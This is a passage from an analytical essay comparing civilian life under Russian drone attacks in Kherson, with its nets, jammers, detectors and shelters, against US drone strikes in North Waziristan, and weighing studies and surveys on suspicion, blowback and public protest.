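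One possible reason is that the pilots attacking Kherson can see the people they attack, so they do not need inside information. RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones* (August 2026) reported that recent targets included a garbage truck and a mechanic cycling to work, both of which a pilot could find without an informer. A month later, according to ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026), Russian attacks of all kinds were killing or injuring around 20 people a day, so residents can see that almost anyone might be attacked next.

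This suggests that people may become suspicious of one another when they think the attacker depends on insiders, and may help one another when an outside enemy attacks anyone it can find. The first part fits Waziristan well, but the second is too simple, because people there helped one another too. Villagers can be generous to people they know and still watch strangers closely. In July 2012 drones fired at labourers resting in a tent in the village of Zowi Sidgi and killed eight of them. Villagers ran to help, and a second volley killed ten more people. "It is only the poor villagers who help each other," a resident told Amnesty International. When a strike destroyed a bakery in Miranshah that May, only local residents and neighbouring shopkeepers helped.

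An outside enemy does not prevent suspicion either. Some residents of Kherson worked for the Russians during the 2022 occupation. That March, Ukraine made it a crime to publish the positions of its troops without permission. Its security service has since arrested many people, including some in Kherson, on suspicion of sending Russia the locations of soldiers and equipment. Gaza is an even clearer example. In August 2014, the day after an Israeli air strike killed three Hamas commanders, Hamas gunmen shot 18 Palestinians accused of informing.

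These cases suggest that a common enemy isn't enough to unite people, but they fit the idea that suspicion follows attacks that seem to need inside knowledge. The Hamas commanders were in hiding, so someone or something must have given them away. People may also wonder who or what revealed the target when a missile hits a barracks in Ukraine, but not when a drone drops a grenade on a cyclist. If this is right, the same person in Kherson could suspect a spotter after a missile strike and trust strangers' drone warnings the next morning.

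In Kherson, someone who suspects a neighbour can call the police, and a court will hear the case, but in Waziristan militants might kill the neighbour within days. Such killings would make people wary of one another even if nobody believed that drones needed informers, so the militants may have caused some of the distrust that Waziris blamed on drones.

The evidence about trust is also weaker for Kherson than for Waziristan. The law schools asked Waziris about trust, whereas the investigators in Kherson were mainly documenting attacks. People at war also have good reasons to tell a journalist about their neighbours' kindness and keep their suspicions to themselves, and those who distrusted their neighbours most may have already left the city. Ukrainian police records could provide a better test. If people suspect informers mainly when an attack seems to require inside knowledge, the records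 should show more reports of suspected spotters after missiles hit military buildings than after drones attack people in the street.

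## Nets, detectors and shelters: how civilians protect themselves and how attackers respond

Kherson's defence against drones begins at the river, where the army jams their radio signals. Soldiers and police shoot at the drones that keep flying, city workers hang nets over the roads, and people caught outside can run to a concrete shelter. The last layer is the precautions residents take themselves, such as a parent checking a chat group before walking to the bus stop. These measures do not make the city safe. Zabrisky (2026), in *How Kherson Became a Live Testing Ground for Drone Defence*, reports that the regional governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, told a press conference in a bomb shelter that no system anywhere could fully protect a city from drones. Human pilots steer most of the drones sent against Kherson, and they adapt to the city's defences.

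### Jamming and fibre-optic cable

Most small drones send video to the pilot and receive commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture or the controls, and the drone usually crashes or drifts off course. The Ukrainian army has built a line of jamming antennas along the riverbank. According to Ukrinform's *Three-tier system to defend against Russian drones built in Kherson region*, the region's electronic "wall" works on 15 frequencies at once. Jamming suits a city because it can stop many drones at the same time without anyone having to see them first.

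Russian crews responded with drones that unwind a thin glass fibre as they fly. The fibre carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Zabrisky reported in January 2026 that both armies were using these drones. The Kherson region's deputy head, Tolokonnikov (2026), said in *Zelenskyy raises alarm over Russia’s escalating ‘human safari’ in Ukraine* that their number around Kherson had risen significantly by May. In *Popry wse: Die Drohnen-Fänger*, Hasselhoff (2026) met Sascha, a street sweeper in one of the worst-hit districts, who now picks up more fibre and drone wreckage than any other litter.

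Some drones on both sides also carry software that recognises targets automatically, according to Zabrisky. If a drone can keep following a car after losing contact with its pilot, jamming may come too late to save the driver, and a machine would have done part of the targeting. In the attacks on civilians that Human Rights Watch documented in Kherson, human operators controlled both the flight and the weapon.

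### Guns and interceptors

If jamming fails, defenders have to shoot the drone down. Kushnir's *'This Is My Home'* (2026) follows police units in Kherson that try to do this. Russian attacks constantly interrupted RFE/RL's interviews with them. The army also flies interceptor drones. UNITED24's *Kherson defenders receive devices to counter russian aerial reconnaissance* (2026) reports that the government's fundraising platform supplied 50 of them in March 2026 for 2.2 million hryvnias, along with jamming equipment worth 8.5 million. Each interceptor therefore cost about $1,000. Human Rights Watch puts the price of a typical Russian quadcopter at a few hundred to two thousand dollars, so an interceptor can cost as much as the drone it targets.

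In July 2026, soldiers told RFE/RL's Ukrainian service that Russian drones had begun to dive in a fast spiral. One said that defenders could not shoot the drones down at that speed, but that the drones seldom hit their targets this way. The gun crews had apparently made the pilots fly less accurately, a benefit that counts of intercepted drones leave out.

### Nets over the roads

Nets work without electricity or a gunner. Workers string them over roads, often as tunnels, so that drones get tangled or explode before reaching a car. Olha Maliarchuk, another deputy head of the region, told the local news site MOST that the city uses a fine mesh with 25-millimetre openings, which can also stop dropped munitions.

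Workers began hanging nets in Kherson and along the road to Mykolaiv in July 2025. By 24 October they had covered 64 of the 394 kilometres that Prokudin said needed protection, MOST reported. Ukrinform's *На Херсонщині антидроновими сітками закрили близько 270 кілометрів доріг* (2026) reports a total of about 270 kilometres by 23 September 2026, a little over two-thirds of the goal. Most of the netting is outside Kherson city. When the region had 178 kilometres, only about 17 were in the city.

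Prokudin told MOST that no drone had yet flown through a net tunnel, though Molniya drones had pierced nets at military sites and then fallen onto the road. In September he published photographs of several drones tangled in nets above the city's streets. He is responsible for the nets and has reason to praise them, but the photographs are good evidence that they sometimes work. Yaroslav Shanko, who heads the city's administration, told MOST that the nets were effective but did not give full protection. In April 2026, after nine months of net building, drones still damaged or destroyed at least 230 vehicles in the region.

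The price of a kilometre of net has risen from 1 to 1.2 million hryvnias to about 1.8 million (some $40,000), because materials and fuel are more expensive and fewer suppliers will deliver to the front. The 124 kilometres still missing in September would cost about 223 million hryvnias ($5 million) at that price, not including repairs.

The region's accounts are harder to follow. *Kherson Oblast authorities reveal how much is being spent* (Muravskyi, 2025) reports that the region spent 500 million hryvnias on nets between January and early September 2025, and another 435 million on military units. A third of its budget was going to defence. At 1.2 million hryvnias a kilometre, 500 million should pay for more than 400 kilometres of net, but only 64 kilometres were up six weeks later. Much of the money may have gone on materials not yet used or on nets over buildings. Investigators also allege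 that officials bought nets at inflated prices through shell traders, but the alleged loss of 6.4 million hryvnias is far too small to explain the gap. Maliarchuk says the case has made contractors reluctant to work for the region.

In February 2026 the national government also added 1.6 billion hryvnias ($37 million) for netting and set a target of 4,000 kilometres of netted road along the whole front by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Ukraine to cover 4,000 km of roads* (2026). At $40,000 a kilometre, that money would pay for about 925 kilometres. By the end of June crews had installed 887 kilometres and were adding 9.2 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (2026). At that pace they would finish the year with about 2,600 kilometres. In September the government promised another 789 million hryvnias.

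Some of the material costs almost nothing. Hasselhoff describes a yard on the edge of Kherson full of old fishing nets from Europe. Regional authorities test donated nets and reject the weak ones. Nets now also cover streets in the eastern cities of Izium and Kramatorsk, and main roads around Kharkiv, Sumy and Zaporizhzhia.

Russian crews attack the nets and the people who hang them. Drones have struck installation teams, and Maliarchuk says explosions, fragments and tangled drones regularly tear the mesh. London Loves Business' *How Kherson is building a 200km sky shield against Russia’s drone lab* (2026) reports that drones routinely drop thermite, which burns at about 2,000 degrees, to open gaps for other drones. According to the same article, much of the 430 kilometres of net installed across Ukraine between February and April replaced stretches destroyed days earlier.

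This claim is plausible, though a London business site is a weak source for it and Maliarchuk did not list fire among the causes of damage. Human Rights Watch recorded drones dropping incendiaries on a shop and parked vehicles in 2024, and in June 2026 people in Kherson told RFE/RL's Ukrainian service that Russian forces had started "burning out" the city. If crews are replacing so much net, the total length installed overstates the length protected.

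### Warnings, detectors and shelters

Nets cover few courtyards and side streets, so people there need to know when a drone is close. Warnings in the chat groups, which can be as brief as "I hear a drone!", depend on somebody hearing the drone. On 15 October 2024, Volodymyr Mikhin's neighbours told him they had neither seen nor heard a drone that morning. He drove as far as the main street, where a munition exploded about five metres in front of his car. Online warnings also need a working phone network. Valeriy Sukhenko's part of Antonivka had no mobile reception for months after an attack damaged a mast. When drones wounded him and his wife, a neighbour had to run to a church to call for help.

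City workers carry hand-held detectors that intercept the video a drone sends to its pilot. A worker who sees his own van on the screen knows that he may be the target. Nobody in Waziristan had such a direct way to tell. The Irish Times reports that Shanko once found himself in a drone's view, and that his driver escaped by racing round corners at more than 120 kilometres an hour.

A fibre-optic drone sends its video through a cable instead of by radio, so this kind of detector can't pick it up. Russian crews made both jamming and detectors less effective by switching to these drones. A detector may even increase the danger to its owner if he takes a blank screen to mean that the street is clear.

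Russian pilots also learned to wait for targets. Residents told Human Rights Watch in 2024 that they had seen drones parked on rooftops, which saves their batteries until an operator sends them to attack. A parked drone is silent, so someone can listen at the door, hear nothing and walk out in front of it. Anastasia Pavlenko may have done this before a drone rose from a roof and chased her as she cycled.

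Drones have also scattered small antipersonnel mines, which are easy to miss among leaves. Serhii Dolhov, a tractor driver, stepped on a mine near his home, and the blast almost severed his left foot. "I am always looking up for drones, I wasn't looking down for mines," he said. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that a drone had laid the mine, but his explanation shows how people watching for drones can miss mines on the ground.

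The city has put 250 concrete shelters on its pavements, and people can also wait for a bus behind concrete. In Antonivka, the ambulance medic Nastya and her neighbours would run to a shop protected by concrete blocks, hide there and then run on. A shelter only helps people who are close to it. In a hypothetical case, if a man hears a drone 150 metres away flying towards him at 60 kilometres an hour, he has nine seconds before it reaches him, enough time to run perhaps 35 metres.

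Improvised cover gives less protection. Mykola Hyadamaka, 67, raced home with a drone behind his car but fumbled with the gate, and shrapnel hit him before he could get indoors. Volodymyr Oleinichuk crawled under a shed while a drone circled. "I heard how he was looking for me," he said. The operator waited for him to come out, then dropped a grenade beside the foundations.

### How many drones get through

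Officials publish a single interception rate for the region. Tolokonnikov writes that between January and April 2026 Ukrainian forces stopped about 55,000 of 58,000 Russian drones:

55,000 ÷ 58,000 ≈ 0.948

This is a success rate of 95 per cent, but 3,000 drones still got through in 120 days, or 25 a day. If Russia doubled its launches and the rate stayed the same, 50 would get through each day. The defenders would have to stop 97.4 per cent to keep the number at 25.

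Launches have risen steeply. The four-month total averages about 3,400 a week, but by mid-May Tolokonnikov put the weekly figure at around 5,500, compared with 2,500 a year earlier. In the first week of June there were more than 5,600, of which the defenders stopped 93 per cent, according to Ukrinform's *Херсонщину за тиждень атакували понад 5,6 тисячі російських дронів*. The other 7 per cent comes to about 390 drones, or 56 a day, which is 40 per cent more than would have got through at the earlier interception rate of 95 per cent.

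The number of casualties has not followed the number of drones. For 2025, officials reported 97,000 attack drones, 93,000 of them destroyed, with 130 people killed and 1,195 injured by drones. In the first four months of 2026, drones killed 35 people and wounded 385. The daily averages are:

| | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 266 | 483 |
| Drones that got through | 11 | 25 |
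| People killed or injured by drones | 3.6 | 3.5 |

On these figures, more than twice as many drones got through each day in early 2026, but they killed or injured about the same number of people. Nets and shelters may be the reason. Fewer people may also have been outdoors, especially as the 2026 figures cover mostly cold months and no summer.

The comparison depends on counts that only the defending side can make. Zabrisky gives the 2025 total as about 100,000 drones, but also says that the 93,000 destroyed were 97 per cent of the total, which would make the total about 96,000. If 100,000 is right, about 19 drones a day got through in 2025, and the increase in early 2026 was much smaller.

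Officials can also count only the drones they notice, and those on cables are harder to detect. If another 2,000 had got through undetected between January and April, the total getting through would have been 5,000 and the true rate 92 per cent. Tolokonnikov was appealing for foreign help, so he had reason to show both that the defences worked and that they needed strengthening. The casualty figures also come from officials, but they are probably more reliable, since most of the wounded go to hospital.

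### What collective protection requires

People in North Waziristan and Yemen had none of these defences and could do little beyond staying apart. This was partly because of the weapons used, since a net that catches a quadcopter will not stop a Hellfire missile, and the sound of a drone is little use as a warning where people hear it all day. The people of Kherson also have a government that wants to stop the drones, whereas Pakistan's had secretly agreed to let them fly and Yemen's accepted the US strikes. The men at Datta Khel had told the army about their jirga, but this did not protect them. Armed groups hid from the drones, which considerably hampered their own operations, but a villager who copied them might have looked more suspicious.

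Money is a smaller obstacle than organisation, at least for nets. Finishing the planned routes would cost $5 million, a large sum for a region under fire but a small one for a national government or its allies. Someone also has to choose the roads, test the mesh and send crews back to mend it, and jamming must not disable the defenders' own radios and drones. Maliarchuk thinks the main routes could have nets by mid-2027 if funding is steady and the danger does not grow. Most places would still be uncovered. On one day in early November 2026, Russian forces attacked the city and 31 other settlements in the region, according to The Kyiv Independent.

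Since August 2026 the authorities have also given free netting to residents, shops and housing associations, because municipal workers can't keep up. Recipients have to install it themselves, according to Korabelov.info's *In Kherson, free nets to protect against Russian drones are being distributed* (2026). This should help blocks of flats that have a ladder and a few residents fit enough to do the work, but it will do less in the districts near the river, where most of the people who stayed are old.

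People also need permission to protect themselves. In Kherson, residents can post drone sightings openly. In Waziristan, people who set up jammers or ran public warning channels would have been interfering with a covert operation that their own government had approved. They would have risked being taken for militants by the army or for spies by the militants.

Ukrainian regional officials choose the routes for nets together with military commanders, and Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko has justified the work partly as a way to keep the army supplied (Odessa Journal (2026)). Civilians therefore tend to get nets first on roads that soldiers also need. The same is probably true across the river. *Инженеры повесили более 200 км антидроновых сетей в Херсонской области* (2026), from the Russian military broadcaster Zvezda, reports that Russian engineers had covered 200 kilometres of road there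 by August and that the nets protect both troops and civilians. But sharing a road with an army also has a drawback for civilians, because military vehicles are lawful targets and give drone crews a reason to watch the road.

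## Whether the threat subdues people, provokes them or moves them to protest

The residents of Kherson know who is attacking them, but in North Waziristan, anger over a strike could turn against the Americans, the Pakistani government that let them fly drones there, or the militants whose presence had drawn the drones.

US officials expected the strikes to weaken militant groups and frighten the survivors. Critics predicted blowback, meaning the strikes would create more militants or attacks than they prevented. Most researchers have tested these predictions by counting attacks by armed groups in Pakistan. Machines intercepted phone signals there and helped analysts find patterns, but people chose the targets and fired the missiles.

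### Fewer attacks near the strikes

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimated the effect of the drone programme as a whole. In the year before it began, the area it covered had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They found that the programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month, so it may have cut insurgent violence by half or more.

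The missiles didn't destroy enough fighters and equipment to explain so large a fall. Mir and Moore attribute much of the rest to fear. Militants moved about less, communicated less and trusted one another less because they thought a drone might find them, and a group that can't meet or use its phones has trouble organising an attack. According to Saeed and Spagat's *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, Mir and Moore put the share of this anticipatory effect at 75 per cent. Fighters reacted much as their neighbours did, with commanders cancelling meetings just as elders stayed away from jirgas.

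Mir and Moore have to assume, to credit the programme with the fall, that violence in the area would otherwise have followed the same course as in the comparison areas. They offer further statistical and qualitative evidence, but the war makes any such comparison difficult. The Pakistani army launched a major offensive in Bajaur in 2008 but not in North Waziristan until 2014. If an offensive provoked attacks in the comparison areas, North Waziristan would look calmer beside them even if the drones had no effect.

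Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), asked whether a district had fewer terrorist attacks in the weeks when drones struck it. They counted strikes and attacks in each of FATA's seven districts for every week from January 2007 to September 2011, a total of 1,729 district-weeks. Districts averaged 0.88 attacks a week overall, but 0.68 in weeks with a strike. Attacks also killed and wounded fewer people in those weeks, and militants attacked fewer tribal elders.

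Their key assumption is that the exact week of a strike is close to random. Clouds might hide the target, another war might need the drone, or the official who had to approve the strike might be off work. If such accidents decide the timing, weeks with and without strikes should otherwise be alike.

Militants' own behaviour could undermine this assumption. Commanders who spend a week meeting to choose a new leader, for example, are easier to find and too busy to plan attacks. That week may well have a strike and few attacks, even though the strike prevented none. The weekly count also doesn't show the order of events within a week, so a quiet Monday is partly attributed to a strike later that week. Johnston and Sarbahi found no evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week, and militants who merely put off attacks for a few days could have produced the same result.

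### More attacks across Pakistan

Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, tried to get round these problems by using wind as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the number of strikes but has no other connection with terrorism. Drones are light enough for strong gusts to ground them, and neither the Taliban nor the CIA can control the wind.

They first used the strongest gust in Miranshah on each of 4,018 days from 2006 to 2016 to estimate how many fewer strikes took place on windy days. They then used only this wind-related variation in strikes to predict terrorist attacks across Pakistan over the following week. They assumed that wind affects later attacks only through its effect on strikes. In support of this, they found no clear relationship between gusts and terrorist attacks or Pakistani army operations on the same day.

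A simple comparison of strikes with later attacks showed almost no connection, but the wind method suggested that one strike caused more than four extra attacks a day for the next seven days. Mahmood and Jetter calculated that drone strikes were responsible for 16 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan during those years, and for 2,964 deaths. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), puts the figures at up to 19 per cent and more than 3,000 deaths.

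The main estimate in the 2019 version is too large to take literally. It comes to 4.377 extra attacks a day, and there were 420 strikes:

4.377 × 7 × 420 ≈ 12,900

The data contain only 11,461 attacks from all causes. Mahmood and Jetter reached the much lower figure of 16 per cent by counting each strike's effect for one day instead of seven. Windy days tend to come in runs, so the estimate may combine the effects of several strikes rather than give the effect of one.

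Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) found a more serious problem in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*. They reproduced every published result, but when they compared each day only with other days in the same year, the link between wind and strikes disappeared. A standard measure of the link's strength fell from about 19 to about 1, and economists usually want at least 10. In 2013 and 2014 there were, if anything, more strikes on windy days.

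Wind had seemed to predict strikes because the calmer years happened to have more strikes. But years also differ in many other ways, including the strength of the Taliban and the army's plans, so strikes are only one possible reason for any increase in terrorist attacks in the calm years. The idea behind the method is good, but without a reliable link between wind and strikes it can't show that strikes caused terrorism.

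Saeed and Spagat used cloud and rain in North Waziristan, and the closure of an American drone base in Pakistan, to estimate how drone strikes affected violence. They counted only suicide bombings, from July 2008 to the end of 2016, and concluded that each strike caused at least one within a month, usually less than 400 kilometres away. By their calculation, 27 to 33 per cent of Pakistan's suicide bombings in that period were reactions to drone strikes. Strikes that killed leaders provoked the largest reactions.

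Their method requires that clouds, rain and the base closure affect suicide bombings only through strikes. This is more plausible for the weather than for the closure, which happened during a crisis in relations between Pakistan and the United States that could have influenced militants in other ways. The result also conflicts with the other of the two studies that best support blowback. When Mahmood and Jetter looked at suicide attacks separately, they found no significant increase in the two months after a strike.

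### Whether the results fit together

Some of the disagreement may come from researchers studying different areas. Johnston and Sarbahi studied the tribal areas and their surroundings, as did Mir and Moore, while the studies that found an increase in attacks counted them throughout Pakistan. *The drawbacks of drones* describes how strikes could reduce violence in one place and raise it in another. Militants move to cities to escape the drones, but there they are on unfamiliar ground and face a stronger state, so they turn to attacking civilians.

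Johnston and Sarbahi checked whether violence had moved elsewhere, and found slightly less of it in neighbouring areas. But they looked only within 150 kilometres of the districts under attack, and Karachi and Lahore are much further away. Geography can't fully explain the dispute, however, because Mahmood and Jetter reported an increase inside FATA as well as outside it.

The studies also count different attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi included only attacks on civilians. In Mahmood and Jetter's data, more than half of all attacks were on government targets, including the armed forces, and attacks on these targets rose the most after drone strikes. If militants took revenge on the army but left villagers alone, both findings could be correct. The studies cover different periods too. Johnston and Sarbahi's data end in September 2011, before terrorist attacks across Pakistan peaked at almost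 seven a day in early 2013. By then, drone strikes had fallen far below their 2010 level.

A drone programme can have a different effect from a single strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant threat reduces attacks in a district from 20 a month to 8, but militants carry out 2 more in revenge for particular strikes. Researchers who study the whole programme will find that attacks fell by half, from 20 to 10, while those who study what happens after each strike will find that strikes provoke attacks. Both findings are correct, but an official deciding whether to end the programme needs the first.

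The evidence that violence fell near the strikes is stronger than the evidence that it rose across the country, because two studies with different methods found the local fall and the wind study has a serious weakness. Displacement to the cities is still plausible, but it would require no new recruits or public anger, so it differs from blowback in the usual sense. *The drawbacks of drones* found that civilian deaths from strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism, whereas strikes that killed militants led to more attacks on civilians in cities. If grief and outrage were the main cause, one would expect civilian deaths to have a larger effect.

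### Asking people from North Waziristan

Counts of attacks don't measure what ordinary residents thought. In the summer and winter of 2015, Aqil Shah interviewed 147 adults from North Waziristan. In an article republished by Dawn in 2016, he reported that 79 per cent of them endorsed drone strikes. Sixty-four per cent believed the strikes hit militants accurately, and fewer than 15 per cent accepted the theory that families of the dead take revenge. Almost a quarter said drones did psychological harm. In a later article for Lawfare, he gave the total as 167 interviews. In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), Shah concluded that strikes had little effect on militant recruitment in Pakistan or elsewhere.

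Shah found his interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others, because people who would not discuss drones with a stranger might do so if a friend had introduced him. He also sought out a range of people, including tribal elders, journalists, aid workers, and politicians from both nationalist and Islamist parties. However, a chain of introductions tends to stay among people who trust one another. Saeed and Spagat add that the elders, officials, lawyers and reporters in the sample were the sort of people the Taliban attacked, so they had more reason than most to welcome the strikes.

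The Stanford and NYU law schools' sample leaned the other way. Neither set of interviews can show what share of the district supported the strikes, but together they show that residents could be terrified of drones, glad of them, or both.

In 2011 CAMP, a Pakistani organisation that works in FATA, asked a much broader sample about the strikes, and 63 per cent said they were never justified. Shah mentioned this survey but pointed out that support was highest in North Waziristan, where most of the strikes fell. The writers Madiha Tahir and Mahvish Ahmad replied that this was misleading. Only 16.3 per cent of respondents in North Waziristan thought strikes were ever justified, and nearly all of them only if the targeting was good and civilian deaths were not excessive. Fifty-eight per cent there said strikes were never justified, as did 71.1 per cent in South Waziristan, the district with the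 second-highest number of strikes.

In his answer, Shah put support in North Waziristan at 21 per cent. It is not clear why his figure differs from theirs, but supporters were a minority on either figure. He considered surveys in FATA unreliable because respondents who feared the militants or the army would give whatever answer seemed safest. He wrote that he had cited this survey because it gave results for each district.

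Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, objects that the same fear could have affected Shah's interviews. He also points out that Shah faulted another survey for missing people whom the fighting had displaced, although Shah's own interviewees came from a displaced population. The political scientist sets out four surveys of FATA, two of them by CAMP:

| Survey | In favour of strikes (%) | Against (%) |
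|---|---|---|
| New America, 2010 | 22 | 76 |
| CAMP, 2010 | 29 | 59 |
| CAMP, 2011 | 6 | 63 |
| Yousaf, 2017 | 27 | 69 |

All four surveys found a majority against the strikes, but a second set of interviews produced results much closer to Shah's. Ansari (2022) interviewed 116 people from all seven districts of FATA for *Precise and Popular*, and two-thirds supported the strikes. They acknowledged that strikes had killed civilians, including at the Datta Khel jirga, but said that most had killed only militants. Many told her that they had opposed the strikes under President Bush and changed their minds between 2009 and 2011, as the targeting improved. The surveys do not show this change, and in CAMP's two, support dropped sharply between 2010 and 2011. Ansari's interviewees were looking back years later, when the Taliban had lost control of the area, and may have remembered accepting the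 drones sooner than they did.

Part of the gap between surveys and interviews may come from how people were questioned. Someone can believe that no foreign country is ever justified in bombing his district and still prefer drones to the alternatives. Many of Shah's interviewees were comparing drones with the army's artillery and air raids, which did more damage to civilians and their homes. A long interview lets people explain such views, while a survey may record only whether they support or oppose drones. Tahir and Ahmad object to the comparison itself, because it means choosing between being killed by the army and being killed by a drone.

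Fear could also have affected the answers differently at different times. In 2010 and 2011 armed groups were hunting spies in North Waziristan, so it was dangerous to praise a drone strike. By the time Shah arrived, the army's offensive had broken the militants' hold on the district and people could criticise the Taliban more freely. That would make his interviews more candid than the earlier surveys, but it would not make his sample more representative.

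One of Ansari's interviewees, from North Waziristan, had seen drones overhead every day for weeks but had never witnessed a strike. He said this was because his village had no militants, and he was confident that he was in no danger. The men at Datta Khel had been equally confident. Support for drones that depends on such a belief about targeting would end if people stopped believing it.

### How many recruits it would take

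Even if Shah's figures were exact, they might have little bearing on recruitment. Tahir and Ahmad point out that militants have always been a tiny minority, and that a few hundred recruits are enough to replenish an armed group. A rough calculation supports them. North Waziristan had some 360,000 people at the 1998 census. If strikes drove one resident in a thousand to take up arms, the militants would gain about 360 fighters. The chance that a random sample of 147 people would include even one of them is:

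1 − 0.999¹⁴⁷ ≈ 0.14

An interviewer would therefore have about a 14 per cent chance of meeting such a person, who would be unlikely to admit to being a militant. Shah's interviewees could still know of cases in their own villages, but according to Saeed and Spagat, only 8 per cent thought strikes created militants, while 71 per cent thought they did not. This is some evidence against mass recruitment, but not against small-scale recruitment.

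More than a dozen of Shah's interviewees were relatives of people killed by drones, and they wanted redress, not revenge. Others told him that tribal revenge is taken between equals, often within the same extended family, and never against a country. Elders argued that a duty of revenge should have turned people against the Taliban first, because the Taliban had killed hundreds of tribal leaders. However, relatives who had joined the militants were unlikely to be available for interview.

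Militants evidently believed that anger over drones was useful to them. Mahmood and Jetter describe a Pakistani Taliban magazine that ran a story about a six-year-old boy who vows to avenge family and friends killed by drones. Nobody has the membership lists that would show whether such propaganda attracted recruits.

Much of the argument depends on what counts as blowback. Butt complains that Shah never defines the term but seems to require that strikes create more terrorists than they remove. This is a high bar, since by the New America Foundation's count drones killed between 1,910 and 3,071 militants in Pakistan, and recruitment would have to exceed that. Butt says the word originally covered any unintended consequence of a covert operation. He thinks the Taliban's murder of maliks and their relatives, whom they accused of helping the CIA, is an obvious example under that definition.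 The strikes led to these murders of North Waziristan residents, even though the murders created no new enemies of the United States.

Butt's definition makes more sense for a resident. A claim about net blowback can hide the fact that the people who benefit are not the ones who suffer. A programme that saved soldiers in Afghanistan and shoppers in Lahore would pass Shah's test even if it led to the murder of a malik in Miranshah.

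The same difficulty arises with attacks abroad. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York in 2010, named drone strikes among his reasons when he pleaded guilty, along with the American occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan. Shah thinks Shahzad would probably have become a terrorist even without drones. Drawing on trial testimony and research on radicalisation in the West, Shah argues that social networks, online propaganda, immigrants' conflicts over identity and the wider American wars mattered more. Butt replies that this standard is impossible to meet because a terrorist is unlikely to object only to drones. Shah is more convincing on how often drones were the main cause, and Butt on whether they contributed at all.

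### Why people near and far believe different facts

Elsewhere in Pakistan, opinion was much less divided. In a 2014 national Pew survey of people who had mostly never been near a drone, 66 per cent disapproved of drone strikes, 3 per cent approved and the rest gave no opinion.

In The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, Daniel Silverman offers an explanation for the gap. People usually interpret news to suit what they already believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A man in Karachi who distrusts the United States hears about a strike and assumes that it killed children, and being wrong has no consequences for him. A man in Miranshah may distrust the United States just as much, but his safety depends on knowing whether the missile hit a militant's house or an ordinary one.

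In Silverman's account, the two sides of the blowback debate had been looking at different populations. He thinks residents of the tribal areas generally recognised that the strikes were fairly precise, at least compared with what the army and the militants did. These residents made up about 2 per cent of Pakistan's population. Most other Pakistanis learned about the strikes from hostile media and believed that drones killed women and children indiscriminately. Silverman and his colleagues found something similar in Iraq, where people who had lived under American bombing of the Islamic State were less likely to believe false stories about the bombing.

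The explanation fits the Associated Press investigation, in which villagers near strike sites identified most of the dead as militants. But it covers only one of the things people need to be right. Residents of North Waziristan had a strong reason to seek the truth and, as neighbours of the dead, often knew who had been killed, but they had no access to the evidence behind a strike. So they could be well informed about the victims and still believe that somebody had thrown a chip into the car.

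People with accurate beliefs about the strikes do not necessarily approve of them. The surveys in the table covered FATA itself, and most respondents there opposed drones too. Some of them may have agreed that the missiles usually killed militants and still objected to the other deaths, the sound of drones overhead or a foreign power's presence. Silverman explains why people near the strikes were less likely to see them as random slaughter, but not why so many opposed them.

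Butt thinks drones did lasting damage to America's reputation in Pakistan. The share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view of the United States rose from 68 per cent in 2010, the peak year for strikes, to 80 per cent in 2012, then fell to 59 per cent in 2014, after strikes had become much rarer. This pattern fits Butt's view, but other events between 2010 and 2012 also angered Pakistanis, including the Raymond Davis affair and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Mahmood and Jetter tried to isolate the effect of drones and found more anti-American protests after strikes, angrier newspaper articles, and more online searches for terms such as "jihad". These results depend on the same wind method and share its weakness, and some people may search for "jihad" just to follow the news.

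### Parties, parliament and roadblocks

National politicians had good reason to be seen opposing the strikes. All the major parties condemned them, the National Assembly and the Senate passed resolutions against them, and in 2012 the opposition politician Imran Khan joined a public protest. Some of this opposition was for show and could not protect anyone in Waziristan. According to a US diplomatic cable from August 2008, which Saeed and Spagat cite, Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani told the American ambassador that he did not mind the strikes as long as they hit the right people. "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it," he said.

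Silverman credits popular anger with more success. He writes that protests and riots forced Pakistan to close American drone bases and NATO's supply routes to Afghanistan, and that resentment helped bring politicians such as Khan to power. Khan became prime minister in 2018, though he had campaigned on many other issues besides drones. The more immediate cause of the closures was an attack in November 2011, when NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post. Within hours the government shut the supply routes and told the Americans to leave the Shamsi air base. Years of anger over drones probably made it harder for the government to respond less forcefully. But the routes reopened in July 2012, and the drones flew from elsewhere.

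Khan's party tried a blockade of its own after a drone killed the Pakistani Taliban leader Hakimullah Mehsud in November 2013. Its supporters stopped lorries on the road through Peshawar and searched them for NATO cargo, which led the United States to suspend its shipments on that route. The party gave up the blockade in February 2014. There were no drone strikes in Pakistan from late December 2013 until June 2014, but press reports attributed the pause to a request from the Pakistani government, which was holding peace talks with the Taliban.

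According to Ansari, the deaths at Datta Khel set off an argument within the Obama administration that led to a review. Afterwards the State Department had more say over strikes, Pakistani leaders received notice of some of them, and the CIA held back while Pakistani officials were visiting Washington. In 2013 President Obama set a standard of "near-certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians. Saeed and Spagat attribute that year's tighter rules to pressure from human rights groups and a few European governments. The rules were probably the most useful result of outside criticism, and the pressure for them came from people who could reach the officials in charge.

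### Families who wanted an answer

People in North Waziristan had fewer means of protest. They could not vote out an American president or find the pilot, and they risked reprisals from militants or the army if they spoke too freely. But they could stop traffic, and in June 2011 mourners blocked the main road with coffins, which drew attention to the victims' names and jobs. The mourners got no explanation from the United States, and the strikes continued.

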